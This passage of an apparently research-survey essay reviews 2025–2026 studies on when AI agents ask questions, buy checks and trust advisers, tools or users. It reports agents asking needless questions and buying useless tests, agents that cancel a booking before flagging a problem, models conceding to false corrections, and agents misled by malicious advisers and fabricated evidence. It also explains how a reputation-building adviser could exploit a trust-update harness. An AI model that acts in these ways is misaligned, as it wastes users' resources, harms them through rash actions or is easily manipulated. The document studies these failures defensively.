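| Qwen2.5-7B trained to correct false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right more than half the time although it rarely had all the information, so many of its correct answers were guesses. The two trained models were equally accurate, but one asked needless questions almost five times as often as the other. The trained models are small and the others are old, so the table is more useful for understanding scoring than for judging current systems.

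The training rewards are a likely reason for the extra questions. The model lost 2 points for answering before the last turn but only 0.8 for asking about nothing on the list, so the rewards favored asking when the right action was unclear. On another benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the trained ones did so for only 62.5% and 50%. All the reported rates for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were only eight such requests. AskBench counts a question as redundant only after the model has obtained everything it needs, so it misses pointless questions that come earlier.

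Tests that include only incomplete requests can't detect an agent that asks about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent should act. The other differs in one way, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability p would get a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

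The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the 263 pairs right, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. A common error was to act before raising a problem. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, leaving the traveller with no booking. A judge who read only the final message might have given them credit for caution, so the benchmark also checks the log for actions that changed something. But it gives the same credit for a refusal as for a request for clarification, so it doesn't measure whether the agents asked good questions.

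### Paying for checks that can't help

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, can calculate regret exactly. In each of their 324 scenarios, an agent works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, offer help or pay for a safe alternative. The prompt states every probability and cost. The experimenters can therefore work backwards from the last decision and find the expected total cost of any action a after any history h:

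Q(h, a) = expected cost now + Σₒ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o)

Here o is the agent's next observation, and V is the lowest Q available from that point on. The regret of an action is Q(h, a) − V(h).

One scenario has three jobs: a small one of type X, one of type Y, and a large one of type X. A partner has a 0.7 probability of being good at each type, independently. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise, which averages to 72%. For each job, the agent can delegate to the partner or pay for a guaranteed backup.

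| Job | Loss if the partner fails | Price of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Small X | 4 | 1.8 |
| Y | 8 | 2.6 |
| Large X | 12 | 3.5 |

After the small job, a software update resets the partner's ability at X with probability 0.4, making it good or bad with equal chances.

1. If the partner succeeds at the small X job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%. Allowing for the update brings this down to 72.5%. Delegating the large X job then has an expected loss of 3.18, so the agent should delegate.
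2. If the partner fails at the small job, the chance falls to 25%, and the update brings it up to 35%. Delegating the large job would cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup.
3. The Y job tells the agent nothing about X, so its result shouldn't affect the last decision.

Delegating the small job costs 6.63 in total on average, and buying the backup costs 7.54. Most of the 0.91 difference comes from the first job, but about 0.23 is the value of seeing how the partner did.

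The table shows how often each of seven models made the best decision at all three stages. The other columns come from 74 scenarios in which the agent could begin by testing one of two collaborators, one of whom might later be replaced. The test was worth buying in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32.

| Model | Best decision at every stage | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
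|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

The models bought 108 needless tests in total. Of these, 61 couldn't have lowered later costs even if they had been free, because the agent's best action was the same whatever the result. Phoning a source with a 45% error rate about the invoice is useless for the same reason. In all but one of the 108 cases, the model tested the collaborator who was going to stay. That choice is reasonable because what the model learned would remain true, but the information helps only if the agent can use it.

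The other 47 tests were worth something but less than they cost. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would reduce later costs by only 0.046 on average, so buying the test raises the expected total cost by

0.30 − 0.046 = 0.254

from 10.009 to 10.262, allowing for rounding. Six of the seven models bought it. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw the source pass and made the best possible choices from there on, so its later decisions gave no sign of the mistake.

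This mistake adds only about 2.5% to the total cost. Counting errors can rank models differently from measuring their regret. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the best decision more often than GPT-6 Luna (93.2% of the time versus 91.0%), but its average regret was higher (3.7% of the gap between the best and worst actions versus 3.0%). The margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear which model is better.

Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but spent too much on protection. In one pair of tests, a partner has been working under a basic contract. The agent should keep that contract if the partner's work passes a check and switch to a more expensive performance contract if it fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a pass and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models would have passed a test that scored only whether their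 choice changed with the result of the check.

Giving the models better probabilities didn't reliably improve their decisions. When Chu and Huang gave them the exact posterior in 24 of the scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five wrong that it had previously got right. GPT-6 Luna corrected four and got three wrong that had been right. Judging what a partner is like and deciding how to respond seem to be partly separate skills.

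GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a language model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it knows the numbers. An agent in an office has to estimate those numbers, as the methods for choosing questions require, and errors in the estimates could easily matter more than errors in the calculation. Each model also attempted each scenario only once, and no scenario involved more than three decisions.

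### What ordinary work reveals

An agent can often learn about a partner without buying a test, by arranging the work so that the results are informative. In 15 of the scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more at the time but gave the agent information it could use later.

In one of these, an agent has to plan a route with the help of two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, while relying on one adviser costs 1.860. But if the agent reserves both, it learns only whether at least one of them worked. If it relies on one adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right and can use this in the next two rounds. Relying on one adviser therefore has a lower expected total cost, 8.681 compared with 9.282 for reserving both.

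GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first choice in all 15 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna did so in 12. In 14 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 took the action that was cheapest at the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 15.

Chu and Huang also tested versions of seven of these situations in which the agent could pay 0.4 for an explicit audit that gave the same kind of information. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times, although it had never chosen the informative option when that option was part of ordinary work. Qwen3.8 27B chose correctly in all seven audit versions, compared with one of the seven original versions.

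The audit was the right choice in all seven cases, so a model that bought every check on offer would also have got a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of the 32 tests that weren't worth having, which suggests that it was reacting more to the offer of a check than to what it could learn from one. Seven cases are too few to settle whether these models understand the value of information but fail to notice it in everyday work.

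### Measuring trust by what an agent pays to check

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies how checking changes as agents get to know a partner. Four agents play a game in which each knows one of four puzzles, and the team escapes only if someone submits all four answers correctly. An agent can check another's answer by spending one of its four coins to see that agent's puzzle and solving it itself. A wrong submission eliminates the agent that made it. If nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that controls when it is wrong.

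Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks when it remembers earlier games with a reliable partner than when it remembers nothing. Comparing each model with itself separates trust from general caution. The last column of the table comes from games in which the scripted partner sometimes failed.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Reduction | Survival when the partner sometimes fails |
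|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 44% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost everything and did worst. Of its deaths, 99% came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer, and 1% from wrong submissions. This result depends on the game's severe penalty for delay. An accounts agent that can hold an invoice for a day without penalty could be much more suspicious.

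When the partner failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at it, while the two Claude models checked the whole team more after a single failure. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner. When the two failures came four games apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as if it had checked all four puzzles equally. Responding to timing this way would be a mistake if errors were independent, but it could be sensible if they come in runs, as when a clerk has the wrong file open.

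Chen ran only five to ten series of games for each condition and didn't calculate the best policy, so the experiment shows that most of these models adjust their checking, but not whether they adjust it by the right amount. The partner also failed on a fixed schedule, whatever the other agents did. A saboteur who told the truth at first to build a reputation would benefit from an 85% drop in checking, because his first lie would be much more likely to succeed.

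## Testing how language agents respond to false answers

The unreliable partner in Chen's game had nothing to gain from its failures. In other experiments, language agents received false answers designed to mislead them. Several of these experiments measure vigilance, which in psychology means the ability to accept good information and reject bad. An agent that distrusts every source avoids being misled but also rejects useful answers, so a test of vigilance needs both honest and deceptive sources.

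### Helpful and malicious advisers

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of task. They posted the paper in February 2026 and revised it in October.

- In web navigation, the agent followed links between websites to find a safe download of a video game without installing a virus.
- In online shopping, it had to find the best of four listings for the same item and avoid a scam.
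- In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixed a security flaw.

A separate model, GPT-5, played an adviser. It was told the right choice and sent a sentence or two of advice before each decision, arguing for that choice in one condition and against it in the other. The agents were told only that the advice came from another player.

| Task | Number of tasks | Success with no adviser | Success with malicious adviser | Success with helpful adviser |
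|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online shopping | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Across six models, malicious advice cut the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In online shopping, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than the 25% expected from picking at random. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

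The task sets are small. Each web navigation task is worth 25 points, so the largest fall, 75 points for Claude Opus 4.8, amounts to three tasks. The overall effect is convincing because every model did worse with the malicious adviser on every kind of task. The differences between models are much less certain.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate how good the advised action would be, from −1 to 1. The malicious adviser's choices averaged −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can tell good actions from bad but trust advisers too readily to use this ability. The ability varied by task and model. In web navigation, the helpful adviser's choices averaged only 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the malicious adviser's choices an average of −0.17 across the three tasks.

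### How the vigilance harness works

If a model can recognise a bad action but follows the advice anyway, it may help to make it judge the action without reading the advice. Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that does this. It is a program that controls what the model sees and combines its answers:

1. The model reads the advice and states which action it recommends. The adviser's arguments go no further.
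2. In a separate conversation, the model rates that action with a number v from −1 to 1.
3. The program treats the rating as evidence about the adviser. The likelihood of the rating is (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 if the adviser is malicious.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to update λ, its current trust in the adviser:

   posterior = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

5. It moves its trust only part of the way to the posterior:

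   new λ = λ + α|v|(posterior − λ)

Here α is a fixed update rate.
6. In a third conversation, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.
7. The program weights the model's own choice by τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone, and the adviser's choice by λ. If the two choices differ, the program uses the one with the larger weight.

Suppose trust starts at 0.5, the update rate is 0.5 and the model succeeds alone 70% of the time. If it rates the advised action at −0.5, the posterior is 0.25 and trust falls to

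0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375

If the rating is +0.5 instead, the posterior is 0.75 and trust rises only to 0.5625. Trust is below 0.7 in both cases, so the agent ignores the advice. The agent can follow the first piece of advice only if its rating is above about 0.89. At a steady rating of +0.5, trust would pass 0.7 only after four recommendations in a row.

This caution explains the harness's results. It raised the success rate by 36.4 percentage points under malicious advice and lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice. Agents using it succeeded 67% of the time with the malicious adviser and 74% with the helpful one, close to the 71% they achieved with no adviser. The harness therefore works mostly by making the agent act as if it had no adviser.

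Lowering τ makes the agent listen more to every source, including malicious ones. With τ at 0.2, the success rate under malicious advice was only 1.4%. Even when the model rates a first recommendation at −1, trust stays at 0.25, which is enough to outweigh the agent's own choice.

Whether the harness is worth using depends on how many advisers are malicious. Call that share m, and suppose that all failures are equally bad:

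| Policy | Expected success | When it is the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advice with no protection | 91.1 − 60.5m | m below about 32% |
| Use the harness | 73.9 − 7.0m | m between about 32% and 39% |
| Ignore the adviser | 71.2 | m above about 39% |
| Warn the model that the advice may be manipulative | 75.5 − 26.8m | Never |

The limits are rough because they come from only 24 tasks. But the harness gains little over ignoring the advice, which is the baseline for judging any defence against bad advice. The warning in the last row recovered 18.1 points when the advice was malicious and lost 15.6 points when it was helpful.

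The harness's formulas create another weakness. Three recommendations rated +1 raise trust from 0.5 to 0.94. If the model then rates the fourth at −0.5, trust falls only to 0.91, so the agent takes an action that it has judged harmful. An adviser who builds a reputation before lying, as in Sobel's model, could exploit this. The experiments didn't test this because their advisers had fixed aims. Rejecting every action with a negative rating would remove this weakness, but the agent would also reject good advice that it had misjudged.

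The harness depends on accurate ratings. Robinson and colleagues also tested the models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models were worse at recognising bad moves in this game, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to concede

An agent can resist lies by becoming harder to persuade of anything. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measure this general resistance separately from the ability to tell a valid correction from a false one.

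The test used questions that each model had answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A scripted user then objected to the model's answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. The user disagreed plainly, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. A model could therefore judge most objections only by working through the question again.

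The hit rate H is how often the model gives in when the user is right. The false-alarm rate F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong. Two measures from signal detection theory, which studies decisions based on uncertain evidence, combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero if the model is equally likely to concede whether the user is right or wrong. The bias, c, is positive for a model that tends not to concede and negative for one that concedes easily.

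When the user claimed expertise, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave in 60.8% of the time if the user was right and 6.7% of the time if the user was wrong. After a small correction that keeps rates of 0 and 1 from producing infinite values, z(H) is 0.27 and z(F) is −1.48. This gives

d′ = 0.27 + 1.48 = 1.75

c = −½(0.27 − 1.48) ≈ 0.60

So GPT-6 Luna discriminates fairly well and is somewhat reluctant to change its answer.

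| Model and type of objection | Instruction | Concedes to a wrong user | Concedes to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | Standard | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | Demand evidence | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain disagreement | Standard | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | Standard | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
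| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed expertise | Standard | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed expertise | Demand evidence | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Of the seven models, only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling valid corrections from false ones. Llama corrected almost every mistake when the user pointed it out, so it would score very well on a test that used only valid corrections, but it also abandoned almost every right answer when the user said it was wrong.

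Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited textbooks that the models couldn't look up: both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. The citations also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling whether the user was right, even though they contained an extra clue. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model could use any real ones it recognised. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made the GPT-6 models give in less often.

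### Why demanding evidence made agents stubborn

Basta and colleagues tried to improve discrimination by instructing the model to recheck its answer if the user only insisted or claimed status. The model was to change its answer only if its own check or a specific argument supported the change, and to ask for reasons if the user gave none.

The instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's threshold for conceding (c) under every type of pressure but did not reliably improve its ability to discriminate (d′). Llama discriminated better with the instruction, but it had conceded to nearly everyone before. The instruction barely changed how often Ministral 3B conceded.

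The design of the test helps explain this. The user never offered evidence that the model could check. Models asked questions in about 17% of conversations, but the user didn't answer them. A model could only tell whether the user was right by working through the problem again, which it could already do without the instruction. If users never supply evidence, demanding it will mostly make an agent stubborn with all of them. The experiment doesn't show how the instruction would work with users who can explain themselves.

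A shift towards stubbornness can still be worthwhile. When users claim expertise, the instruction prevents GPT-6 Luna from making 6 bad concessions per 100 wrong objections, but makes it miss 29 more corrections per 100 right ones. If both kinds of objection are equally common, the instruction is worthwhile when a bad concession is more than about five times as harmful as a missed correction.

Basta and colleagues also tested whether similar kinds of pressure from users would make a customer-service agent break a rule. The agent was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that the customer had passed verification. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had easily given up correct answers in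 the first experiment. Ministral 3B did worst, breaking the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

The contrast suggests that an agent doesn't need to be a good judge of people if a clear rule bases its action on a signal the other person can't fake. This supports keeping permissions separate from beliefs, as Tang and colleagues recommend. However, all the requests came from a single template, and the system message was always correct.

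### Do models consider a speaker's motives?

According to the theory of strategic sources, an agent should interpret an answer in light of what the speaker stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, test whether language models do this.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then saw another player's number and could revise their guess. The models moved their guesses less towards the number when the other player had offered it as advice than when the models had secretly seen that player's real answer. People show the same pattern, which makes sense because a player giving advice may want to mislead. But asking the models to reason step by step made them move further towards both kinds of number, much further than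 people did.

The second experiment compared models with a mathematical account of rational trust. In this account, a speaker deciding what to recommend considers

w × (listener's payoff) + (1 − w) × (speaker's payoff)

where w is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a friend with w = 0.8 could recommend a product that would lose the listener 50. If the friend earns a commission of 100, the total is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 100 = −20, so the friend does better to stay silent. If the commission is 1,000, the total is 160 and the friend recommends it. A recommendation from this friend is therefore fairly reassuring at the lower commission and much less so at the higher one. In the full account, the speaker is only more likely to choose the message with the higher total, and the listener uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the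 message.

Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn, from nothing to $1,000. The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with the rational predictions at above 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For reasoning models, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.

They then used transcripts of 300 sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, and the correlations fell below 0.2. The prompt in the controlled test had stated the relationship and the payment, but here the models had to work out the motives from a long sales pitch. Reminding the models to consider intentions and incentives brought their judgements much closer to the rational predictions.

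These correlations measure whether a model trusts the right speakers more, but not whether it trusts them by the right amount. Adding the same amount of excess trust to every speaker would leave a model's correlation unchanged. The experiment with adverts also compares the models' inferences with a theory of what they should infer, not with the true quality of the products. The models Wu and colleagues used are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

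### False tool results

An agent may also trust a claim more because of its format. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has an expensive subscription and saves the guess in its notes. Later it searches its notes and gets the guess back in the same format as a database record, although nobody has checked it.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied a simple version of this in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in one of several places:

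- When the code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model never adopted it in 22 usable trials.
- When it appeared in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. In a repeat four days later, it did so in 7 of 24, compared with 0 of 24 for the assistant's statement.
- When the user had announced two records in advance, the model adopted a code from ordinary text in all 60 trials and one from a tool result in 57 of 60.

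How the task introduces a claim seems to matter more than whether a tool delivered it. The first two results suggest that agents give special weight to tool outputs, but in the third, plain text worked at least as well once the user had presented it as a record to consult.

Following these records wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the model had no evidence against the planted code and the instructions described the records as context for the task. Bronder also tried adding details to the tool result, including an "unchecked" label. The model used the code in 25 of 36 trials without these details and 18 of 36 with them, too small a difference to be sure that the label helped. Both counts include trials in which the planted code was correct, which is fair because the model couldn't tell which trials those were.

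Before these studies, Bronder gave the model a free and perfectly reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and got every answer right. This shows that it would check when checking was free and the task encouraged it. Chu and Huang found that many models also buy checks that can't help them, so a test with a free and useful check can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of checking everything.

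### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested models on false claims backed by false evidence. One language model drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove the conflicts. Seven models then rated their belief in 4,800 false claims on a scale from 1 to 5.

On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief score fell from 1.94 without evidence to 1.72 with the first drafts. One round of rewriting raised it to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. Across the models, belief rose by 93.0% on average. The evidence also changed GPT-5's recommendation in 29% of the cases where Wan and colleagues asked it what to do.

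Some increase in belief was reasonable, because human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and an agent that mostly meets honest reports should take a credible one seriously. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and good evidence turns up for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. An agent that sees such evidence should be 67% confident in the claim. If people fabricate equally good evidence so often that it turns up for 80% of false claims too, the agent should stay at 20%. The right response depends on how common fabrication is, and the experiment gave the models no way to estimate this.

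Wan and colleagues also tested putting a warning before the evidence. A separate model read the evidence and wrote the warning, which described the deceptive purpose behind the evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, average belief fell by 31.8%.

Every claim in the test was false, so the test can't show whether the warnings improved judgement or would have reduced belief in true claims just as much. To show that a model can recognise deceptive intent, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the evidence supported the claim, and it found support about 99% of the time. But honest evidence also supports the claim it accompanies, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell deceptive evidence from honest evidence.

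### Advice that nobody asked for

| Experiment | Does the test include both true and false answers? | How could the agent judge an answer? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Yes | By assessing the options itself | Few tasks; advisers never change sides |
| Basta and colleagues | Yes | By reworking the question or, for account changes, reading the system message | Users never explain themselves |
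| Wu and colleagues | Not in the tests of recommendations and adverts | By considering the speaker's motives | No measure of whether trust led to good choices |
| Bronder | Yes, but the agent can't tell them apart | In the main studies, it couldn't | One model and one artificial task |
| Wan and colleagues | No | By using what it already knew | Can't separate vigilance from distrust |

An agent's success can fall even if it hasn't believed a lie. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for simulated users who are difficult to deal with but keep the facts of the task intact. These users lowered success in all 28 combinations of agent and subject area, by a median of 22.9 points. Some of the damage done by Robinson and colleagues' malicious adviser could likewise come from confusion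 rather than misplaced trust. Their helpful adviser shows that extra messages needn't do harm, but this doesn't rule out confusion, because a clear message is easier to handle than a confusing one. Counting how often agents took the exact action the malicious adviser recommended would measure trust better.

None of the five experiments in the table lets the agent decide whether to consult the doubtful source. The adviser comments on every decision, the user objects without being asked, and the recommendations, records and evidence are already in the model's input. Bronder's agent could choose whether to use a checking tool, but that tool was reliable. Basta and colleagues' agents could question the user but got no reply. They did so most often after simple repetition (22% of conversations) and least often after a citation (9%), even though citations were the most misleading type of claim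 for many of them. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, agents could choose whether to pay for a test of a partner, but the partners failed by chance.

This choice matters because an agent can avoid a bad source entirely by not asking it. In Robinson and colleagues' tasks, if the adviser is malicious with probability m, consulting it without protection changes the average success rate by

19.9(1 − m) − 40.6m = 19.9 − 60.5m

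percentage points. An agent that could choose should consult the adviser only if m is below about 33%, or about 25% if asking costs as much as losing five points of success. An experimenter could tell the agent m and the price, vary both, and measure its regret. A gullible agent could do well on such a test by staying away from bad sources, while one that sees through most lies could do badly by paying for advice it then ignores.
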